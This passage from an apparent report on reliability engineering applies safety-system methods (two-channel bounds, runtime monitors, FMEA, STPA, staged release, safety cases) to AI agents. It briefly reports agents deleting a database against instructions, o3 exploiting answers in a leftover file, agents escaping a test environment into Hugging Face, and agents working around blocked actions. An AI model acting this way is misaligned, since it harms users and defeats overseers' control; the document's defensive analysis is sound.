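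According to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1989), the primary system was to protect against all faults and the secondary system only against the "less unlikely" ones. The plant therefore depended on the primary system alone for the rarest events. This can still be acceptable. If such an event happens once in 10,000 years and the primary system misses one in 1,000, a missed event will happen about once in 10 million years.

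The bound also assumes that p_A and p_B are known. In practice an assessor has to estimate them, and the two estimates may be linked. If A fails a test, the assessor may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust B less as well. Suppose the assessor thinks the requirements are equally likely to be sound, in which case p_A is 0.0002 and p_B is 0.002, or poor, in which case p_A is 0.0018 and p_B is 0.018. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of the products is 1.64 in 100,000, about two-thirds more than the product of the averages.

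Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some common cause, such as a mistaken requirement, defeats both channels:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest a C of 1 in 100,000, which roughly doubles the result to 2 in 100,000. If better engineering cut both p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the system's failure probability at about 1 in 100,000. *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reported the same pattern for the real plant, where common causes rather than random breakdowns limited the reliability that engineers could claim.

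A later method avoids C by having assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too, they can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. That leaves a 15% chance that the claim is wrong, and the method sets no limit on how often the system might fail in that case.

British regulators applied similar reasoning to a later reactor design, the EPR. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) describes significant concerns about how the designers had arranged its control systems. The designers responded by claiming less reliability for the computer-based systems and adding a safety system that uses no computers. They also changed the network so that the main protection system can send data to less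 critical systems but not receive it, which makes the protection system harder for a fault elsewhere to corrupt.

### Automatic recovery on the F-16

In runtime assurance, a monitor watches a complex system in operation and takes over near a safety limit. One of the best-known examples keeps properly working F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. Such crashes can happen when a pilot loses consciousness in a tight turn, becomes disoriented or concentrates too hard on a target. The US Air Force had 34 of them between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people, according to DefenceTalk.

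The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) combines the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at that moment. If that path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The rule is the same as in the car and lorry example, except that the capable controller is a human pilot.

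Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft after it entered service in late 2014. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness and came round during the automatic recovery. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, but the saves are plausible given how often ground collisions used to happen. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these collisions. A count of saves does not test that estimate, because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. The flight tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Even if all of them succeeded, the rule of three would only support the claim that the system fails in fewer than about one in 530 similar dives.

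*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This makes sense because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would want to switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Once off, it couldn't protect them. The system avoids most false alarms by waiting until the last moment to act, and pilots can also override it.

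Auto GCAS has a simple recovery manoeuvre and a simple definition of danger, although the system as a whole is not especially simple, since it has to predict the aircraft's path and depends on an accurate map.

A similar monitor could let engineers use a controller that they cannot verify. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis…* (2022) plans a hypothetical flight test of a neural network that flies an aircraft under such a monitor, because testing the network alone might take hundreds of billions of hours. The standards body ASTM (2021) published design and test practices for drones that use this approach to contain complex software. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the monitor for a learned system into three guards, one each for the system's operating environment, the health of its equipment, and its behaviour. A behaviour guard alone might not detect that fog had made the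 system's sensor readings worthless.

### When no safe state is available

A reactor can drop its control rods, and a car can usually stop. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, Crenshaw (2008) applied Simplex to a laboratory's test cars, which had been colliding because the vision system sometimes lost track of them. Now a car stops if its location is uncertain.

An aircraft in flight cannot be made safe just by switching off a flight computer that is giving bad commands. If a monitor does this, something else has to fly the aircraft, such as the 777's backup control laws. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend monitors for parts that the larger system can manage without. The backup also has to handle the situation in which it takes over. A controller that can only hold the aircraft level may be no help in the middle of a landing.

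### False interventions

If either of two channels can shut down a reactor, the plant is less likely to miss an emergency but more likely to shut down unnecessarily, which can happen at any time. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, a shutdown system that fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed led to an expected loss of $1 million a year. Adding a backup that cuts the failure probability to 2 in 100,000 reduces this loss to $20,000 a year. If each unnecessary shutdown costs $5 million, the backup pays for itself only if it causes fewer than about one unnecessary shutdown every five years.

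Some false interventions are dangerous as well as expensive. In May 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty electronics, on the assumption that the aircraft could not roll that fast. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays for a while. Littlewood and Rushby note that the monitor worked as specified. Proving that the program met its specification would not have helped, because the specification was wrong.

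Efforts to prevent false alarms can also disable a monitor. In February 2005 two engines of an A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks had plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel was calculating the right commands but could not send them to the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

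### Monitors that share a sensor

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising near Learmonth in Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief false spikes in the angle of attack. To filter out such spikes, the flight control computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds after detecting one, but another spike could get through if it arrived just as that period ended. The aircraft's automatic protections responded to a dangerously high angle that did not exist and pushed the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people.

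The protections caused the harm here, while the pilots were flying normally. Littlewood and Rushby attribute the accident to the filter's poor algorithm, which had no backup of a different design. They add that sensor processing can be a single point of failure even when the programs that use the data are diverse. Even a perfect monitor would have made the same mistake if given the same filtered data. To avoid it, the monitor would have needed an independent source of information, as MCAS did, and a rule for handling disagreement between the sources.

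Separate sensors can break, and they may give different readings when nothing is wrong, which leads to more false interventions. Engineers can account for the parts that the main system and the monitor share by adding those parts' failure rate to the product of the main system's failure rate and the monitor's probability of imperfection. If the failure rate of shared sensors is higher than that product, improving the monitor does little to reduce the total.

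### Harms that no simple rule can recognise

Auto GCAS works because altitude is easy to measure and hitting the ground is always bad. It cannot prevent a pilot from attacking the wrong building, because a terrain map doesn't show which building is the right target. Similarly, "do not hit a pedestrian" is a short rule for a self-driving car, but a monitor can apply it only if it can detect pedestrians, and there is no simple formula for that.

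Engineers can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one, like "do not hit anything solid". A radar sensor and a few lines of code can enforce this without identifying the object. But the cruder rule will also stop the car for a blowing plastic sheet if the radar detects it, and it does not prevent harms that involve no collision, such as blocking an ambulance. The simple part can guarantee safety only against the harms its sensors and rules cover. Protection from all other harms depends on the capable part.

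### What fail-safe means for an AI agent

For an AI agent, the trusted part can be a small program between the model and its tools that checks each requested action against fixed permissions before it runs. Permissions written into the model's instructions are less reliable because the model can ignore them, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a customer's database. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete the database, the request would have failed with an error.

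A useful check usually has to look at more than one action. Suppose an agent can give refunds of up to $50 each. A thousand refunds of $40 would all pass, and the company would lose $40,000. To enforce a limit of $2,000 a day, the check only has to store one more number, the day's total. Some wrong refunds will still go out, but the company can't lose more than $2,000 a day on them.

Littlewood and Rushby's bound suggests how much such a check could help, but it relies on the assumption that a fault in the backup does not make the main system more likely to fail. This is reasonable for a reactor, but an agent may behave well until it finds a loophole and then exploit it, as o3 did when it found the answers in a leftover file. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action in one task in 1,000 when the check has no loophole, but in one task in 20 when it has one. If there is a 1 in 100 chance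 of a loophole, the bound is 1/20 × 1/100, or one in 2,000. Using the rate without a loophole would wrongly give one in 100,000. Engineers can measure an agent's failure rate with the check in place, but the figure may be far too low if a loophole opens later.

The agent must also be unable to change or bypass the check. The agents that broke into Hugging Face bypassed the isolation OpenAI had intended. A permission program on a separate machine, with passwords the agent never sees, comes closer to meeting Sha's requirement that faults in the capable part cannot corrupt the trusted one.

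Another AI model can check things that a fixed rule cannot, such as whether a refund seems justified. However, it is too complex to be possibly perfect, and it may make the same mistakes as the agent, as different coding agents did with each other in Ron and colleagues' experiment. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate the effect of shared failures with ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they always fail together. They also examined seven methods of making AI models safe and tentatively concluded that many of them would fail under the same conditions.

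Reversible actions give the trusted part more time. The car's switch has to act before the braking distance runs out, and a check on an agent has to act while someone can still undo what the agent did. If deleted files go to a holding area for 30 days, the check has 30 days to catch a bad deletion. Delaying payments by an hour has a similar effect, as does the FAA's one-hour delay before copying its database to a backup. A published password can't be made secret again, and an email may do its damage as soon as someone reads it, so these actions need a check beforehand.

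That check is often a person who must approve the action, and this works only if requests are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter flags every harmful action but also 1% of the harmless ones. The person will see about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one and may start approving them out of habit, much as the Therac-25 operator in Tyler pressed "proceed". Asking for approval only for irreversible actions reduces the number of requests and keeps the protection where it matters most.

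When a check blocks an action, the agent should normally stop and report the problem. A capable agent may instead look for another way to finish the task, since finding alternatives is part of what makes it capable.

Developers can try to train a model to give up on a task rather than work around a rule. This training might well make the model safer, but it changes only the capable part of the system. It lowers p_A in the two-channel bound, and engineers can measure the improvement by testing. It does not add a second channel, because a model that misjudges a task might also misjudge whether it is working around a rule. A company still needs a way to cut off the agent's access that does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

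Stopping can also do harm if it leaves a job half done. An agent that stops between taking money from one account and adding it to another has lost the customer's money. Databases have long avoided this by grouping such steps into a transaction, which either completes or has no effect, and an agent's tools can work the same way. Longer jobs need a planned stopping point. If an agent is moving a hospital's records to a new system, the old system has to remain usable until the move is complete, so that staff can still read the records if the agent suddenly stops.

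## What does a reliability programme for AI require?

A reliability programme for AI has to be continuous because test results apply only to the version and conditions tested, and a check on an agent's actions works only while someone keeps it up to date. Engineers define what counts as a failure and look for possible causes. They then release the system gradually, monitor it, and retest it when something changes.

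A hypothetical AI agent schedules maintenance at a chemical plant with 400 pumps, valves and compressors. It reads sensor records, manuals and technicians' calendars, and creates about 50 work orders a day. It cannot start or stop a machine itself, but technicians carry out its orders. Two pumps, A and B, circulate cooling water, and at least one must be running at all times.

### Defining failures and the envelope

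The plant's engineers first write down what counts as a failure. They might include a late safety inspection, an order that takes a machine out of service while its backup is unavailable, and a change the agent had no authority to make. They can track orders that only waste a technician's afternoon separately, without counting them as failures.

Pan and colleagues would also count unsound reasoning as a failure, even when the answer is right. If the agent picks the correct pump after reading another pump's records, no harm results, but the same mistake could lead it to the wrong pump next time. Such cases are hard to find because, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, the explanation a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer. Engineers can check which records the agent opened, but they can't fully audit its reasoning.

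By the same definition, an agent succeeds if it asks a planner for help when it lacks information. An agent that asked about every job would never fail, so the plant also needs to record how many jobs the agent completes without help.

The operational envelope might cover the 400 machines in normal operation, with current manuals and working sensors. It would leave out the annual shutdown, when far more jobs need the same cranes, and any machine with less than three months of records. Planners would schedule the excluded work themselves. The software that passes jobs to the agent should enforce these limits, since the agent may not recognise a job it shouldn't handle.

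The company that supplies the underlying model cannot define this envelope, because it sells the same model to hospitals and law firms. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that assessors should judge a general-purpose model one application at a time, as aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

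Most terms from reliability engineering still apply, but Pan and colleagues reinterpret several. Stress on a bearing means heat or load, while stress on an agent means reworded requests, failing tools or misleading text in a document. A repair can be retraining, a new instruction or a tighter permission. Exposure, the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, might be measured in work orders or tool calls instead of running hours.

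### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels. The examples here are from the hypothetical plant.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data or its supporting software | A search returns last year's manual |
| 2. Operational loop | The agent's checks, retries and stopping rules | The parts system is slow to reply, so the agent orders the same bearing 40 times |
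| 3. Conduct | An action exceeds the agent's authority or breaks a rule on safety, honesty or privacy | The agent closes an overdue inspection that nobody carried out |
| 4. Network and governance | The links among agents, or the way people oversee them | A second agent summarises the shift log and omits a leak in pump B |

The levels help engineers choose a repair. Retraining the model might reduce wrong answers, but it won't stop duplicate orders if the parts system accepts them. One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues apply them to recent cybersecurity tests, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The agents found a way out of the test environment, continued past the intended boundary and affected real systems, and the people running the tests had weak oversight of the agents.

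The fourth level matters more as companies connect agents to each other. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents passed tasks down a hierarchy. In some hierarchies, longer chains led to more unauthorised actions, even when the agents completed more tasks. The plant should therefore check each order against the original authorisation, since another agent's summary of it may leave out a restriction.

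### Three rows of a failure analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table that engineers fill in before a system enters service. For each way the system can fail, they record the cause, the effect, the signal that would reveal it, and the control that would prevent it or limit the harm. Pan and colleagues list a dozen failure modes for AI. Three of them might look like this at the plant:

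| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | New sensors report vibration in inches per second instead of millimetres | Worn bearings look healthy, so the agent postpones repairs | Readings fall about 25-fold overnight | Reject readings without a unit; planners take over the affected machines |
| Stale memory | The agent's notes list pump B as available after technicians removed it | The agent orders work on pump A | The notes disagree with the equipment register | Delete old notes; check the register before each order |
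| Unsafe action | The agent's account can close any work order | The agent closes an inspection that nobody carried out | The order has no technician's signature | Let only technicians' accounts close inspections |

In the first row, suppose a bearing needs repair when it vibrates at more than 7 millimetres per second. A badly worn one vibrates at 10, which the new sensor reports as 0.39. A capable agent might notice that this is implausible, but it might conclude that someone has replaced the bearing. A rule that rejects readings without a unit would reject this one whatever the agent concluded.

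If the engineers wrote down the effect of stale memory, they would see that deleting notes after a day isn't enough on its own, because a note can be wrong for most of that day. The third control is the strongest because it makes the action impossible. It fits the advice of Pan and colleagues to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restrict its access like an untrusted computer account's.

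Engineers often rank the rows by scoring severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiplying the scores. A rare but deadly failure (10 × 2 × 5) and a frequent nuisance (2 × 10 × 5) both score 100. A high severity score should therefore be a reason to act, whatever the total.

### Can engineers quantify novel failures?

FMEA's frequency score may be little more than a guess for an AI model. Khlaaf objects to using FMEA for AI because engineers developed it for hardware parts, which fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, and many AI failures come from interactions that a list of parts leaves out.

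Khlaaf adds that nobody can quantify novel failures of AI models the way engineers quantify those of control equipment, because the models are so large and their behaviour is partly random. Reading a model's design doesn't solve this, because the design determines how the model learns but not what it learns.

The objection is strongest for failures that nobody has imagined, because they have no row in the table and no count, and weaker for failures that engineers have defined. If a version of the agent creates 3,000 representative orders and none takes a pump out of service while its backup is unavailable, the rule of three puts that version's rate of this failure below one in 1,000. Pan and colleagues also give no probabilities in their table, and they reject failure rates based on incident reports without a measure of how much the system was used. They and Khlaaf disagree mainly about whether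 the table is useful without probabilities.

Engineers can estimate roughly how often new kinds of failure will appear. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, that uses the share of incidents whose kind has been seen only once. If the plant has recorded 40 incidents and six of them were the only one of their kind, the chance that the next will be of a new kind is about 6/40, or 15%. This assumes that conditions stay the same, so a new model could invalidate the estimate. The method also doesn't predict how severe the new failure will be, which often matters more.

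### What STPA adds

Khlaaf recommends methods that examine the whole system. One is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. It starts from unsafe commands rather than broken parts. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use it for AI because a system can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. For the plant, the analysis has four steps:

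1. The engineers name the losses they want to prevent, such as an explosion, and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as having both cooling pumps out of service.
2. They draw the control loops. The agent sends orders to technicians, the technicians stop and start machines, and sensor readings and completed orders go back to the agent. Managers set the agent's targets.
3. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to end it too soon or too late.
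4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about.

The command "service pump A" is unsafe if the agent gives it while pump B is out of service, or withholds it while A's bearing is failing. To find out how the first case could arise, the engineers trace the information the agent uses. On Monday afternoon, the agent checks the equipment register, finds that B is available and schedules A for Tuesday. That night an operator stops B because of a leak and records this in the shift log, as the procedure requires, but the agent doesn't read that log. On Tuesday a technician stops A, leaving the plant without cooling.

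Nothing broke, and everyone followed the procedure, so an FMEA could easily miss this sequence. The agent's check of the register didn't help because the situation changed afterwards. A better control is for the technician to check with the control room, immediately before stopping A, that B is running. This check would also work for orders from a human planner.

STPA can also reveal problems that develop slowly. Suppose the agent services pumps so well that they rarely fail. Its supplier later trains a new model on the plant's records, which show frequent servicing and few breakdowns. The new model might learn that servicing is unnecessary.

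Barrett and colleagues limit their framework to fairly simple control systems and leave out groups of agents and AI that modifies itself. STPA also gives no probabilities, and its results depend on the diagram. If the engineers leave the shift log out of the diagram, they will probably miss the accident. Using both methods makes sense because broken sensors are easier to find in a list of parts and missing connections in a diagram.

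### Releasing the agent in stages

The agent first runs alongside the planners without issuing orders. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, such as finding similar past failures. The agent could then draft orders for planners to approve, and later issue its own orders for warehouse fans and other machines whose failure does little harm. Orders for the cooling pumps might always need a planner's approval.

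The engineers should decide in advance what evidence they need from each stage. At 50 orders a day, it takes 60 working days to collect the 3,000 orders that could support a limit of one serious failure in 1,000. A good record with fans is only weak evidence that the system will work well with pumps.

The security company CrowdStrike skipped this process on 19 July 2024, when it sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world at once. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly.

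The update was a file of rules for recognising attacks. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, published that August, the rules could refer to 21 inputs, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the last input, so the program never tried to read it. The July file required a particular value, so the program tried to read the missing input and went past the end of its input list. Because the program ran in the core of the operating system, this error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the file because it was designed on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs.

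CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one computer in a thousand, about 8,500 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release within minutes.

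CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind. But it treated the rules as content rather than code, and sent them to everyone immediately to protect customers against new attacks. Wanting to protect them quickly was reasonable, but a first stage of even half an hour would have caught this fault. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages and added a check that stops the program reading past the end of the list.

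An AI agent's owner could easily make the same distinction. A new manual, a reworded instruction or an update from the model's supplier can change what the agent does, though it may not look like a software change. A company with 20 plants can try each change at one plant first. This will catch frequent and immediate failures, but probably not a fault that appears once in 100,000 orders.

### Monitoring for drift

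The plant then has to watch for drift, a change in the agent's inputs or surroundings that gradually makes it less reliable. Planners' corrections are a useful signal. Suppose they normally correct two of the agent's 50 orders a day. Five corrections in one day could be chance, but an average of five over a week probably isn't. A cumulative sum chart, a common tool in factory quality control, adds up the excess:

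today's total = yesterday's total + today's corrections − 3

If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. The engineers investigate when the total reaches 9. In normal use, the total tends to fall by one a day and keeps returning to zero, so if corrections occur independently, false alarms should come less than once a year. If drift raises the average to five corrections a day, the total grows by two a day and reaches 9 in about five days. A lower threshold would detect drift sooner but cause more false alarms.

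The assumption of independence is a weak point, because corrections can cluster, as disengagements of self-driving cars do. One compressor breakdown might force planners to change ten orders in a day, even though the agent is no worse than before.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If the planners come to trust the agent and stop checking its orders, they will make fewer corrections, and the chart will look excellent even if the orders are no better. An engineer could guard against this by thoroughly checking 25 random orders each week, including orders that planners had approved.

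### Rollback, incident reports and retesting

If monitoring reveals a problem, the plant must be able to return to the previous version of the agent. It has to restore the model, instructions, tool settings and stored notes together, because the old model may repeat the same mistakes if it reads notes that the faulty one wrote. Orders that the faulty version already issued will still be open, so a planner has to review them.

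The old model may no longer be available. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many AI applications depend on models that other companies maintain and may change without notice. The plant can ask for a fixed version and a notice period in its contract. As a last resort, planners can schedule everything by hand, but this works only if they still practise it.

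Engineers have long used a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) to learn from incidents. For each incident, the plant would record the version of the agent, the information it read, the actions it took, the harm, and how long people took to notice and contain the incident. The plant would also need the total number of orders to calculate a failure rate.

Suppose 12 incidents occur in 6,000 orders, the engineers tighten a permission, and four more occur in the next 5,000. The rate has fallen from 2 to 0.8 per 1,000 orders. But if the change had done nothing, chance would produce a split at least this favourable about 8% of the time. The engineers should keep the tighter permission, but they can't yet be confident that it caused the improvement.

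Each new model also needs a fresh test, for instance on 500 past scheduling problems with known good answers. Two models with the same total score can make different errors. Suppose the old and new models both get 490 right. The old model's ten errors all involved valves, and planners have learned to check its valve orders carefully. Most of the new model's errors involve pumps, so the planners would be checking the wrong orders. The engineers should compare the two models problem by problem and run each several times, since a model's answers vary.

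An agent that rewrites its own instructions or saves new methods for later use also becomes a new version. Pan and colleagues would treat every change the agent keeps as a repair: they would give it a version number, test it independently and compare failures before and after it. They would require a person to confirm any change with serious consequences.

### What standards and regulators ask

A maintenance scheduler may seem to fall outside the rules for safety systems because it never operates a machine. But it can still affect a safety system's integrity level. Suppose an emergency shutdown valve sticks at an average rate of λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and nobody notices until the next test. If technicians test it every T hours, a stuck valve stays stuck for half that time on average, and its probability of failure on demand is about

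λT / 2

With a test every year, the figure is 0.0088, which is in the band for level 2. If the agent postpones the test to 18 months, the figure rises to 0.013, which is only level 1. The plant's owner could therefore lose the level of protection it relies on without any change to the valve.

The current edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, hardly mentions AI except to advise against using it to correct faults at level 2 and above. The third edition, which is not yet published, divides AI into technology classes. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) defines these classes. Engineers can develop class I technology with existing safety methods. Class II needs additional measures, and nobody has identified sufficient measures for class III.

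*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from Britain's standards body, BSI, describes a draft of the new edition. The draft applies directly to class I, but to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it mentions only the hardware that runs the software. A large language model that performed a safety function would probably belong to class III, so its developers would have no route to approval under the standard.

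TS 22440 is still incomplete. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, its first part will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and for AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The plant's agent fits the second case best. ISO/IEC records show that the third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. Until the document is finished, engineers have the 2024 report, which describes methods but sets no requirements.

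The European aviation regulator, EASA, has gone further, though its rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

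Guidance for industrial plants is the most relevant to the maintenance agent, but it is voluntary. CISA and its partners, nine agencies from seven countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies ask owners to understand AI's risks, consider whether they need it, establish governance and testing, and build in human oversight and fail-safe measures. They list drifting process models and bypassed safety procedures among the main risks, and advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

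Nuclear regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada published joint, non-binding principles in September 2024, in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators advise developers to match their precautions to how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has.

Few of these documents set a numerical limit for AI failures, but a car standard that Chinese and American experts began leading in 2026 may set one. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), from China's state radio, quotes the researcher Li Bo as saying that a self-driving system may have at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would then divide this allowance among the AI components.

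That limit is ten times the highest rate in the band for integrity level 1, but a developer could test whether a system meets it. By the rule of three, 30,000 hours without an incident would be enough, and 100 cars driving day and night could complete them in under two weeks. However, Li did not define "incident", and the limit would be far too weak if the word meant a crash. At an average of 25 miles per hour, one crash per 10,000 hours is about twice the rate at which American drivers have reported crashes.

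### Fixed requirements and safety cases

Most of these rules use either fixed requirements or safety cases. With fixed requirements, a regulator or standards body tells the developer what to do, such as test a valve every year. With a safety case, the developer has to argue that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues describe the usual structure of a safety case as claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two.

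The claim might be that no order from the agent can leave the plant without cooling. The argument would be that technicians never stop one pump until the control room confirms that the other is running. The evidence would include the written procedure and audits of whether people follow it. This case is fairly strong because it would hold even if the agent's order were wrong.

A claim that the agent misses no more inspections than the planners did is harder to support, because the plant may never have measured how many the planners missed. Lee and colleagues identify this as a common problem with AI, since developers often compare it with people or older systems that nobody formally assessed.

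Fixed requirements are easier to check. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a test took place, and a company can't use a persuasive argument to avoid a rule that exists because of past accidents. But these requirements change slowly. By the time the next edition of IEC 61508 appears, the current one, which predates every modern language model, will be about 17 years old. Developers can also satisfy a requirement and still build something dangerous, as Boeing did with MCAS, which relied on a single sensor that met the certification rules. Khlaaf adds that developers can't show what a model has learned by following a list of approved development techniques.

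A safety case can deal with new technology sooner, and it makes the developer state its assumptions. Its main weakness is that the developer chooses the argument and gathers the evidence. Leveson has criticised safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed serious design flaws. Many of the people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

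AI makes it harder to keep a safety case valid. Lee and colleagues explain that a traditional case stays largely settled until the next design change, whereas a supplier may change an AI model without telling the owner. The case therefore needs to list the events that invalidate its evidence, such as a new model, new manuals or a new tool. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar approach for the US Defense Department, in which a system keeps its approval only if its owners continue to monitor and recheck it.

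The two approaches can work together. A regulator could impose fixed requirements where the right precaution is already clear, such as releasing updates in stages and recording every version. The developer would argue the rest in a safety case. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* combines the two to some extent, since it covers both technical measures for AI in cars and the evidence for an overall safety argument. To counter the bias that Leveson describes, the plant could have a separate team argue that the agent is unsafe, with access to the same records and the authority to delay its release.
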